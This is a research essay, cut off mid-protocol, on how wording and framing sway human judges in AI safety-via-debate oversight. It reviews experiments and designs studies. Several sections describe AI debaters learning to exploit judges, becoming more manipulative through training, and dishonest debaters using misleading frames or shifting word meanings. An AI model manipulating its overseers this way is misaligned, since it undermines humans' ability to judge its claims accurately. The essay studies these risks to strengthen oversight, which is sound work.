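*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five biases, including framing, according to the legal news site Above the Law. But in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) wrote that no one had yet clearly shown that judges decide cases differently when the facts involve losses instead of gains. They then showed this in eight studies with more than 1,000 sitting judges. The framing of gains and losses affected how the judges evaluated cases that included a salary dispute, a medical malpractice claim and a bankruptcy. Legal training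 and experience therefore do not make people immune to framing. Some of these studies changed the parties' circumstances, such as what someone already owned, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of rewording.

The results for other professions vary. *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out-of-Court Civil Litigation Settlement* found some evidence that lawyers are less affected than other people. The lawyers were also more likely to consider the expected financial value of a case. The physicians in McNeil and colleagues' cancer study were as susceptible to framing as the patients. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than students did.

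Knowing the particular subject may protect people better than general expertise does, as it did for the basketball experts in McKenzie and colleagues' study. A bridge engineer might likewise ignore the difference between "97% are sound" and "3% are defective", but few judges will know the subject of a debate that well.

### Why a strong effect can rank people poorly

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why a task with a large and dependable framing effect may not make a good test for choosing judges. Experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly everyone shows it in every study, but a test for selecting people is reliable if it ranks them in the same order each time, which requires them to differ. If a change in wording shifts everyone's verdicts by about the same amount, the experiment will replicate easily, but the ranking will mostly reflect chance.

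The usual formula for this second kind of reliability is

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

The variance between sessions is any change that affects the whole group, and the example below assumes there is none. Suppose a wording shifts verdicts by 10 points on average, and developers keep the 10% of judges who seem least affected. If the effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

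average effect among the chosen judges = 10 − 1.755 × √reliability × σ

where 1.755 is how many standard deviations the top 10% of a normal distribution lie above the mean, on average.

| True spread between judges (σ) | Measurement error | Reliability | Effect among chosen judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0 points | 1.00 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.20 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 9.6 |

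In the last row, developers reject nine out of ten candidates and gain almost nothing. They would also gain little in the second row if resistance to the pesticide problem, which the test measures, correlated only weakly with resistance to wording in debates. At a correlation of 0.3, the chosen judges would still shift by about 8.5 points.

Geiger and colleagues estimated the reliability of the framing scale at 0.46 in Bulgaria and 0.51 in North America, while earlier estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.72. These figures measure agreement between the problems in one test, so they do not show how similar the ranking would be if people were tested again on another day. In the Bulgarian sample, the scale measured high susceptibility fairly precisely and low susceptibility poorly. It may therefore be more useful for excluding the most easily swayed candidates than for finding the most resistant ones.

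More reliable tests are possible. Berthet raised the internal consistency of a risky-choice framing test from 0.15 to 0.74 by using eight problems instead of four and changing the story between the two versions. An accident involved an autonomous vehicle in one version and a train in the other. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that redesigned attention tests could measure individual differences reliably in under 100 trials.

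A test based on debates would need far more. Suppose each candidate reads many different debates, half in one wording and half in another, and chooses a side each time. If the sides are evenly matched and the true spread between judges is 4 points, the test needs about 625 debates per candidate to reach a reliability of 0.50. Asking for probabilities instead of a choice could reduce that number, because each answer would carry more information.

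### Reflection, written reasons and incentives

Training would avoid the problem of ranking people, but the simplest methods have had mixed results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to think about how they would respond to a different description of the case, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions were a version of "considering the opposite", a common technique for reducing bias. These participants spent longer on the problems, and the median time for the first framing problem rose from 45 to 77 seconds. But the framing and order effects were no smaller, even among the philosophers.

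Asking people to write out their reasoning may work better. Mandel and Kapler describe an experiment in which the framing effect disappeared when people wrote a justification for their choice, and another in which listing the advantages and disadvantages of medical treatments reduced it. Writing forces people to put the options into their own words, which might help them notice that the same options could be described differently. Developers could easily require written reasons from debate judges, though a judge might just copy the winning debater's phrases.

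Higher stakes seem less promising. Rachlinski and Wistrich mention research on professional golfers, who take more chances when trying to avoid a bad score on a hole, despite years of practice and large prizes. Neither payment nor general warnings removed the effect of repetition.

To reduce the effect of wording, Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest training with feedback, or changing how people receive a problem. Their data contain a hint that the second approach can work. When participants had just answered a similar problem in the opposite wording, their choices moved closer to an even split under both wordings, so the gap between the wordings shrank, an improvement that the philosophers' training had not produced.

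## Whether debate reduces or increases the effect of wording

In a debate, one debater can answer the other's "97% of the welds are sound" with "3% are defective". Hearing both wordings may weaken the effect of each, as it seemed to for some of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants. But training rewards both debaters for persuading the judge, so both may learn to use whatever wording is most persuasive.

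### Competing frames in political science

Political scientists have studied a similar question, because voters usually hear from more than one party. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that most framing experiments show each person only one side's way of describing an issue, or frame. They asked Americans about government spending on the poor and about whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Some people heard one side's frame, some heard the other's, and some heard both. For the rally, one frame stressed free speech and the other the risk of violence. People who heard a single frame shifted toward that side, but people who heard both mostly chose the position that fitted their general political values.

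Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, tested equivalence framing with the disease problem and similar problems. Some participants read a problem in one wording and then in the opposite wording. Others discussed it in small groups whose members had read different versions. Both treatments greatly reduced the framing effects and sometimes eliminated them. This is the best evidence that an opponent can cancel a framing effect by rewording the claim.

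Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, found that hearing both sides does not always remove the effect of framing. They gave people arguments that framed urban growth controls and an extremist rally in different ways, and varied how strong the frames were and how often each side's appeared. Two strong opposing frames roughly cancelled out, but a strong frame usually beat a weak one, even if the weak one appeared more often. A weak frame sometimes pushed people toward the other side. So a debater who answers a vivid but misleading description with a dull correction may gain little.

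In these experiments, a frame counted as strong if other people had rated it as effective in a pretest, so a strong frame was not necessarily accurate. People who heard conflicting frames could also fall back on their values, which would not help a judge decide a question of fact.

### When both debaters search for the best wording

In a simple model, the effects of the two sides' wording don't reliably cancel out. Suppose each debater can choose among rewordings whose effects on the verdict average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that one side's effect subtracts from the other's. If both choose at random, the difference between their effects has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points (5 × √2), so luck with wording could decide a close debate.

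In this model, competition makes wording matter less to the verdict if both debaters know the effects of wording and pick the best of 20 versions. Each gains about 9.3 points, and the gains cancel on average. The standard deviation of the difference between their gains also falls to about 3.7 points, because the effect of the best of 20 versions varies less than that of a random one.

This result depends on both sides searching equally hard and having equally good options. If only the dishonest debater searches, it gains the full 9.3 points. It may also have more options, because it can leave out or distort facts that an honest debater would report accurately. If its versions had a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of 20 would gain 14.9 points, putting it 5.6 points ahead even if both sides searched equally hard. Nobody knows whether false claims offer more persuasive wordings than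 true ones.

Developers can have copies of the same model argue both sides, which should make the debaters about equally skilled. But training would still push both copies toward more persuasive wording, because each wins more often when its speeches are more persuasive, even if neither gains an advantage over the other. The verdicts might stay as accurate as before while the model became more manipulative, which would matter if people later used it without an opponent.

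Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They cite another in which debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Both experiments used AI judges, so they do not show what debaters would learn from human judges.

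### The detective-story debates

In their experiment with human judges, Liu and colleagues used debates about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side made three speeches: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal. Judges read the debate but not the story, and they earned a $0.50 bonus for choosing the right side.

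Each story had one unedited debate and 16 edited ones, for a total of 68. The edits made one side return repeatedly to a single early point, use faulty reasoning, use technical-sounding language, or give longer speeches. Each of these four kinds of edit appeared in two versions for each side and changed only that side's accusation and rebuttal. Because the edits helped the right side as often as the wrong one, the researchers could separate the influence of rhetoric from that of the truth.

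| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker's speeches edited | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker's speeches edited | 149 | 49.7% |

The verdict shift of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) is half the difference between the last two rows, so it is an average over the two speaking positions. Compared with the unedited debates, editing the second speaker's speeches moved verdicts 21 points toward that speaker, while editing the first speaker's speeches moved verdicts about 4 points away from the first speaker. This asymmetry may be due to chance, because the figure for unedited debates has a margin of error of more than 10 points. Or perhaps first speakers have little to gain from rhetoric because they already win 71% of the verdicts.

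None of the four kinds of edit had a significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for extra length, but only about 75 judges read each kind, so each estimate could be off by about 11 points. The differences between the kinds were no larger than chance would produce. The experiment provides good evidence that the edits worked as a group, but almost none about which worked best.

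Judges were correct about 51% of the time in both the edited and unedited debates. They were close to guessing, so the same edits might have had less effect in a debate where one side had a much better case.

### What the experiment leaves open

The opponent in these debates could not respond to the rhetoric. When Liu and colleagues edited one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged to keep everything else the same. Each rebuttal answered the content the researchers had planned for the opponent rather than the opponent's words. No debater told the judge that a technical term added nothing or that an inference was faulty, though debate is supposed to defeat bad arguments through such objections.

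The 8.6-point effect shows that a debate format does not by itself protect judges from one-sided rhetoric. It does not show whether an opponent reduces the effect of that rhetoric, because no one read one side's case alone. The experiment also had no debates in which both sides' speeches were edited, so it did not test whether such edits cancel out.

The 8.6-point figure is also a poor estimate of the effect of an ordinary rewording, because the edits replaced whole speeches and sometimes added a reason, and the researchers used only edits that had swayed an AI judge. However, training a debater also selects for speeches that persuade the judge, so these edits may be a fair guide to what it would learn to write.

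The confidence interval mainly reflects uncertainty about the judges. It treats their verdicts as independent, although many judges read the same debate and each read about one of only four stories. Four other stories might give a noticeably different result.

The experiment also did not measure baseline noise, which may have hidden part of the effect. If 15% of judges had reported the opposite of the view they held, a real shift of about 12 points would have appeared as 8.6 points.

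### Whether judges noticed the rhetoric

Judges mostly could not recognise rhetoric for themselves, so an opponent's warning could be useful. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an edited debate said they had noticed biased argument, but so did 49% of those who had read an unedited one. Only 30% correctly named the edited side.

The judges who named the edited side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising rhetoric may help people resist it, but the question came after the verdict, and judges who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. The judges who named the edited side were also no more accurate than the others (52% compared with 51%), as we would expect if they had discounted rhetoric on the right side as well as the wrong one.

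Familiarity with the particular kind of rhetoric made no difference, and neither experience with debates nor attention to evidence consistently protected judges from the effect of wording. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence chose the edited side of an edited debate 69% of the time, slightly more often than judges in general. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations, but most of those who relied on physical evidence had read the two easiest stories.

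### Who speaks first

Speaking order may matter more than any of the edits. Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unedited debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

These differences may have little to do with order, however, because the order never changed within a story. Judges who explained their verdicts were right 72% and 66% of the time in the two stories where the right side spoke first, and 51% and 29% of the time in the two where it spoke second. A first-speaker advantage would produce this pattern, but so would an innocent suspect who looked guilty in each of the last two stories.

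Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge instead favoured the second speaker, who had already seen the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word.

Alternatively, both debaters can write their speeches for each round at the same time. Researchers can then show the same speeches in either order, because neither replies to the other. When debaters take turns, swapping the speeches would put some replies before the arguments they answer.

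### Accuracy with and without an opponent

Most experiments with human judges have tested whether debate makes verdicts more accurate. In early experiments, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve accuracy on questions about long texts, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Results were better in later experiments, particularly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.

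In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI models debated such questions before human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about the disease, could question the AI debaters between speeches. These studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is often wrong.

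| Study | With a debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | 88%, compared with 60% unaided | 78%, compared with 60% unaided |
| Rahman and colleagues | from 63.2% to 70.1% | from 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | from 41.3% to 57.6% | from 51.3% to 48.8% |

The evidence that debate helps is strongest in the first two studies. In the third, the judges who read a debate happened to start below 50% accuracy, so they had more room to improve than those with a single adviser. They finished about 9 points more accurate than the single-adviser group, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

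The 2024 result gives some support to the view that competition cancels out the effect of rhetoric, because the 88% accuracy was for the most persuasive debaters. If persuasive skill had mainly helped the side with the wrong answer, accuracy should have fallen as the debaters improved. But these debaters may have become more persuasive by choosing better evidence, and the experiment did not vary the wording while keeping the evidence the same.

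High accuracy does not imply low sensitivity to wording. Suppose an edit shifts verdicts by *d* points toward the side that uses it, and the right side is the one using it in a share *r* of debates. Then

change in accuracy = *d* × (2*r* − 1)

When each side uses the edit equally often, *r* is 0.5 and accuracy does not change, however large *d* is. This is why the detective-story judges were right about 51% of the time with and without edits. If the correct side used the edit in 30% of debates, a shift of 8.6 points would reduce accuracy by about 3.4 points. Low sensitivity does not imply high accuracy either, since a judge who always chose the first speaker would ignore wording and still be wrong about half the time.

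Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence that an opponent limits how much one persuader can sway a judge. Only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued against it. A debate also always includes an argument against the right answer, but judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. For sceptical judges, the overall pattern of changes did not differ significantly between debates and single-adviser sessions.

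Between 24% and 28% of verdicts changed during a debate. This figure compares verdicts before and after an argument, so it is not a flip rate, which compares verdicts on two versions of the same argument. It combines the effects of evidence, wording and noise, and no participants answered the question twice without a debate in between.

An adviser can also mislead by leaving out information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in earlier human experiments with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can supply the missing information, such as the number of deaths in the disease problem. That would address omissions, which had much larger effects than wording in DeKay's experiments.

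The studies conflict on whether judges know when they are right. Carro and colleagues found that verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. In the detective-story debates, judges who reported high confidence were right less than half the time. Selecting confident verdicts may therefore help only when the debates are informative.

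### What judges believe before the debate

A judge with a strong expectation may read both sides' arguments as support for it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied it in 106 freelancers who answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online.

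The research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but this did not help. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other participants and 75% for GPT-4.

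Debate might have helped here, because one debater's job is to find the reasons for Option B. But a short debate made little difference in the researchers' preliminary experiment. Its 192 participants talked to an older AI model, and half of them also read one argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. The researchers did not test longer debates.

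These results concern accuracy, but they suggest how prior beliefs could affect sensitivity to wording. A judge who already trusts the AI's first answer may read "probably" as harmless caution from the side defending it and as an admission of weakness from the other side. The same edit could then have opposite effects on two judges with different prior beliefs, raising the flip rate but not the verdict shift. Recchia and colleagues point out that in real oversight, judges will often know or guess which answer the AI system favours, so hiding the debaters' identities may not keep judges neutral.

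### Ambiguous words and cross-examination

An opponent can challenge a misleading tone by restating the facts, but ambiguity is harder to answer because a dishonest debater can change what a word means. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this happening when people debated physics puzzles for a non-expert judge, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). In their early, loosely structured debates, the dishonest debater could avoid a question by calling it ambiguous and asking new ones. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also frame the problem misleadingly, then make true statements within that frame. Researchers are still studying the limits of free-form debate, as in Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

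The team therefore had both debaters state their answers and subclaims at the same time, then object to particular subclaims. This removed the advantage of speaking first, but a debater could still exploit an ambiguous word. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are only four. The debater splits this into the subclaims that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent objects, the debater can defend the first subclaim by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7. Each subclaim is acceptable if "between" includes the end points, but the argument counts 5 twice.

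An honest debater could object at the start that "between" is unclear, but it is impractical to define every word in a long argument. The team's solution was cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that has not seen how the debate continued, and quote the answer to the judge. Here the debater would ask whether the range from 5 to 10 includes 5. If the copy says yes, the honest debater can show that the two ranges overlap. If it says no, the second subclaim is false, because 7 is the only prime left. The copy cannot choose the more convenient meaning because it does not know which challenge is coming.

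The same method would work if a debater in the bridge argument used "sound" to mean "free of cracks" in one subclaim and "strong enough for 40-tonne lorries" in another. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater at each stage. The team had to imitate this with human debaters by having them work in pairs, with one partner seeing only the notes from an earlier point.

Cross-examination works by exposing inconsistent answers, so it does not help against wording that is both persuasive and consistent. An earlier copy of the debater would describe the girders in the same reassuring tone, and the honest debater would have no contradiction to show the judge. Someone also has to decide whether two different answers contradict each other. A reader of the report gave the example of one copy answering "dog" and the other "canine". A judge who counted that as a contradiction would penalize an honest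 debater for using a synonym.

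## How to measure the effect of small edits on verdicts

The four views predict different results for the same experiment. In it, judges read arguments with and without a small edit. Some judges read the same text twice, so that we can measure how often verdicts change without any edit.

| View | Flip rate on rereading the same text | Extra flips after a rewording | Average verdict shift |
|---|---|---|---|
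| Verdicts are fragile | Low or moderate | Many | Large |
| Verdicts are mostly stable | Low | Few | Close to zero |
| Judges respond to information in the wording | Low or moderate | Few after a synonym, more after a change of emphasis | Large only if readers also draw different inferences from the two versions |
| Differences are mostly noise | High | Few | Close to zero |

Each view may be right about some kinds of edit and wrong about others, so researchers should report the results for each kind separately.

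### One version or both

The simplest design randomly assigns each judge to read either the original argument or the edited one. Judges have no earlier version to remember and are unlikely to guess what the study is about. This design measures the verdict shift but not the flip rate, and it needs many people. If the edit raises support for one side from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,560 judges per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power) at the 5% significance level.

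If each judge reads both versions at different times, researchers can measure the flip rate as well as the shift, and they need fewer people:

judges needed ≈ 7.85 × (flip rate − shift²) / shift²

With a flip rate of 21% and a shift of 5 points, that is about 650 judges in total. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend that each person take part in both conditions if statistical power is the only concern. But they warn that the order of the conditions may matter, one reading may influence the next, and people may become suspicious about the purpose. Memory can also hide the effect of the edit, as in the framing experiments. Researchers can leave a week between readings, put other debates in between, randomise which version comes first, and ask judges at the end whether they recognised anything.

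Judd and colleagues also describe a counterbalanced design in which judges read each argument only once. One group reads many arguments, half of them edited, and another group reads the same arguments with the other half edited. Every judge reads both edited and unedited arguments, so a judge who tends to believe everything does not distort the comparison. This is probably the best design for measuring the verdict shift alone.

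### The unchanged-repeat control

To interpret a flip rate, researchers need some judges to reread an identical text, because verdicts can change without any edit. Studies of other tasks found that 11% to 32% of verdicts changed on a second reading. Only flips above the rate for the identical text can count as the edit's effect.

The control should include rereadings of both versions, because an edit that makes judges more certain can lower the flip rate. Let *p* and *q* again be the probabilities that a judge favours one side after reading the original and the edited version. If the readings are independent, subtracting the average flip rate on rereading from the flip rate between versions gives

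extra flips = [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

Across many judges, the rate of extra flips therefore equals the average squared change in probability, which is never negative. An excess of 6 percentage points could mean that the edit completely reverses the views of 6% of judges, or that it changes the probability by about 49 points for a quarter of them.

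An edit raises the flip rate by only the square of the change in a judge's probability of giving a particular verdict, so flip rates are very poor at detecting small effects. If an edit raises every judge's probability by 5 points, the flip rate rises by 0.25 points. With baseline noise of 15%, detecting that rise would take about 320,000 pairs of readings in each group, while detecting the verdict shift would take about 470 judges who read both versions. The flip rate is more useful for edits that push judges in opposite directions. If an edit raises the probability by 30 points for half the judges and lowers it by 30 points for the rest, the verdict shift is zero but the flip rate rises by 9 points.

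Memory can also distort the control. Judges may recognise an identical text more easily than an edited one and repeat their first verdict. The baseline flip rate would then be too low, and the edit would seem to cause more flips than it does. Researchers can check for this by comparing judges who say they recognised the argument with those who do not.

### A sample-size example

Suppose 15% of verdicts change when judges reread the same text and 21% change when the second text contains an edit. For 80% power at the 5% level,

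pairs of readings per group = 7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 0.06² ≈ 640

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Each pair of readings shows whether the verdict changed and counts as one judgment in the analysis. If each judge contributes one judgment, the experiment needs about 1,280 judges.

Asking each judge for ten such judgments is cheaper, but ten judgments from one person tell researchers less than ten from different people, because some people change their minds more often than others. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one judge's results are. With *m* judgments per judge, the required number grows by a factor of

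1 + (*m* − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each judge makes ten judgments and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.45. The experiment then needs about 930 judgments per group, or 93 judges in each group and 186 in all, each reading ten arguments twice. If the correlation were 0.2, each group would need about 1,790 judgments, so a pilot study should estimate the correlation. The size of the effect changes the required number even more. Detecting a rise from 15% to 18% takes about 2,400 judgments per group before any allowance for clustering.

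### Sampling arguments as well as judges

If 10,000 people read the bridge argument with "found" or "detected", researchers will learn a lot about that argument but almost nothing about others. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark made this point about experiments on words in 1973. As Wolsiefer explains, an analysis that ignores variation between the materials supports conclusions about new people only if they see exactly the same materials. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) shows that ignoring this variation can seriously bias the results.

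More judges cannot make up for too few arguments. Suppose an edit shifts verdicts by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between arguments. With eight arguments, a study's power (its chance of detecting the shift) cannot exceed about one third, however many judges take part. With 32 arguments, the maximum is above 90%. Researchers often use too few items for the number of participants they recruit. In one area of psychology that Judd and colleagues mention, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

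The remedy is a mixed model, which estimates the average effect of an edit while allowing for differences between judges and between arguments. For a choice between two sides, the model is

log-odds that judge *i* favours the side in argument *j* = β₀ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + (β₁ + *s*ᵢ + *t*ⱼ) × *x*

Here *x* is −½ for the original and +½ for the edited version. The average effect of the edit is β₁. A value of 0.2 would move an evenly divided group from 50% to 55%. Some judges favour the side more than others (*u*ᵢ), and some arguments are more convincing than others (*v*ⱼ). The edit may also affect some judges (*s*ᵢ) and some arguments (*t*ⱼ) more than others. The model treats these four quantities as random draws, so the uncertainty in β₁ covers new judges and new arguments of the same kind. In the statistics language R, with the lme4 package, the model takes one line:

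`glmer(verdict ~ x + (x | judge) + (x | argument), family = binomial)`

Each row of data is one verdict. When a judge reads the same argument twice, the two verdicts will resemble each other, so the model also needs a term for each combination of judge and argument.

A study can cover more arguments if different groups of judges read different ones. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 people who each respond to 15 items. The study covers 15 items if everyone sees the same set, but 45 if three groups of ten each see a different set, and no one has to respond to more items. AI systems can write the extra debates with little effort, so most of the added work is checking them.

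### Checking that an edit preserves the meaning

Researchers can use the two checks described earlier, asking some readers to compare the versions and others to read one version and say what it implies. None of these readers should serve as judges.

Researchers should not use the verdicts they are measuring to decide which edits preserved the meaning. For *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone, and asked ten physicians and five AI models whether each patient needed care. To rule out edits that had changed the medical facts, they repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. This is a reasonable way to test the models, but it would be circular as a test of the physicians, because it removes the cases in which the edit changed their majority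 verdict.

### Graded edits and stated probabilities

To test whether judges respond in proportion to a change in content, researchers need a dose-response series, a set of edits that grow in strength. The sentence about the piers could say that the river "has not", "has almost certainly not", "has probably not" or "may not have" washed away the ground. Readers other than the judges rate how likely each version makes the subclaim, and researchers plot the judges' average verdict against those ratings. A steady slope would suggest that judges respond in proportion to the content, while a sudden drop at the first hedge would suggest that they react strongly to any sign of doubt.

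Researchers can also make a series of rewordings by replacing one, three or ten words in the same argument with synonyms. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model received five versions of the same instructions. Synonyms changed its answers by about 3 percentage points, which was not significant, while turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points. Whether people respond more to sentence structure than to synonyms is unknown but easy to test.

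Changing a subclaim's stated probability gives the cleanest series of edits, because researchers can calculate how much the verdict should change. In the bridge argument, the verdict should move by about 0.9 percentage points for each point of change in the subclaim, provided the judge knows that the subclaims are independent and that the other two stay at 95%. Lowering the subclaim about the piers from 95% to 60% should therefore lower the verdict from 85.7% to 54.2%. A slope of 0.3 instead of 0.9 would mean that judges largely ignore the number, and a slope of 2 would mean that they overreact. Researchers should tell judges that a computer chose the numbers, since a judge might otherwise read a lower figure as a sign that the debater doubts the whole case.

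### Showing that a shift is negligible

A study with too few judges can miss a real shift in verdicts, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the wording had no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied only on a nonsignificant result.

An equivalence test assumes that an edit shifts verdicts by more than a negligible amount unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, researchers choose the largest shift they would consider negligible. They then test whether the data rule out a larger shift in either direction. The shift counts as negligible if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits. A shift of 0.8 points, for example, can differ significantly from zero and still be negligible if the limit is 2 points.

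Psychologists often struggle to justify a limit, but here debate theory can supply one. If a computation is K-Lipschitz with *K* = 5, rewording that moves the answer to each question by no more than 2 points will move the conclusion by less than 10, so developers who can accept that much movement can set the limit at 2 points. By Lakens's formula, if each judge reads one version, judges are evenly divided and the true shift is zero, showing that the shift is within 2 points takes about 10,700 judges per version for 80% power. A 5-point limit takes about 1,700. If each judge reads both versions and 15% of verdicts change, a 2-point limit takes about 3,200 pairs of readings.

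Passing an equivalence test shows only that the average shift is small. Researchers should also report how much the effect varies between edits, because a debater can choose the edit that shifts verdicts most in their favor.

### Finding the most effective edit

The experiment should test a sample of ordinary edits and also search for persuasive wording, as training does. But luck can greatly inflate the score of the best wording found. If researchers test 20 rewordings on 100 judges each, each score will have a random error of about 5 percentage points. Even if none of the rewordings has any effect, the best will appear to gain about 9 points.

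Suppose instead that the true effects average 1 point with a standard deviation of 5, as in the invented rewordings earlier. The winner would score about 14 points in the search, but its true effect would average only 7.6. To get an unbiased estimate, researchers have to test the winner and the original on new judges and ignore the search data. They can run any number of search rounds as long as the final judges took no part in them.

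Testing a chosen edit on new judges measures how well it works on one argument. To test a general technique, such as replacing plain verbs with technical ones, researchers also need to apply it to new arguments.

### When AI judges can screen edits

AI judges can read thousands of rewordings at little cost, which makes them attractive for finding small edits that might change human verdicts. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) recommend using AI simulations of people to decide what to test on real people, but are much more sceptical of using the simulations in their place.

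Models seem better at predicting which messages will have an effect than how large the effect will be. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated respondents read news-style frames about crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus. The pattern of effects correlated at 0.85 with the human pattern, but messages shifted responses on their own topic by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 in people. A better simulation method reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) similarly found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not reliably reproduce their size.

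Models' answers also change after edits that have little effect on people's answers. In the medical cases where most physicians kept the same answer, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average, while the five models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points. Choosing cases by the physicians' consistency favours the physicians, and all five models are old, so the gap may be smaller today. But Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published experiments that gave a similar result. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

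Rewording a judge's instructions has a similar result. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, agreement between a model's scores fell from 0.89 with identical instructions to 0.24 with varied ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In two earlier studies of human annotators, it fell by only about 0.1. But studies of model judges need their own control, in which the instructions are repeated unchanged, because agreement also depends on how much random variation the model's settings allow. The 0.89 came from models set to give almost none. At a more typical setting, agreement was only 0.39 even with identical instructions.

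In the detective-story debates, a quarter of the AI verdicts (97 of 384) moved toward the edited side, while people's verdicts shifted by 8.6 points. This comparison exaggerates the models' sensitivity relative to people's, because Liu and colleagues kept only edits that moved at least one of the six models, which guarantees a shift of at least 17 points among the models.

Researchers can reasonably use AI judges to rank candidate edits by likely effect, and AI judges may also help to find ambiguous arguments. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that a model's answers generally varied more across wordings when people disagreed about the text. But AI judges cannot show how large an edit's effect on people will be, or that an edit that doesn't change the AI judges' verdicts won't change people's. Researchers should therefore also test some of the low-ranked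 edits on people.

If models judge every edit and people judge a random subset, researchers can also use the models' verdicts to estimate the average human shift more precisely. Suppose the models shift by 20 points on average over 1,000 edits, and on a random 100 of those edits people shift by an average of 12 points less than the models do. The corrected estimate for people is then 8 points. The correction removes the models' bias whatever its size, but it improves precision only if human and model shifts are correlated across edits.

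### A complete protocol for debate judges

The following plan tests one kind of edit, replacing words with synonyms, and then adds two smaller experiments.

1. **Write the debates.** Choose 120 factual questions with known answers that few judges will know, including both close and one-sided cases. Two copies of the same AI model write a debate of about 600 words on each, and draft each round's speeches at the same time so that either side can appear first.
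2. **Make the edits.** Replace about five words in one side's speeches with synonyms. Pick the side at random, so that the edits help the right answer as often as the wrong one.
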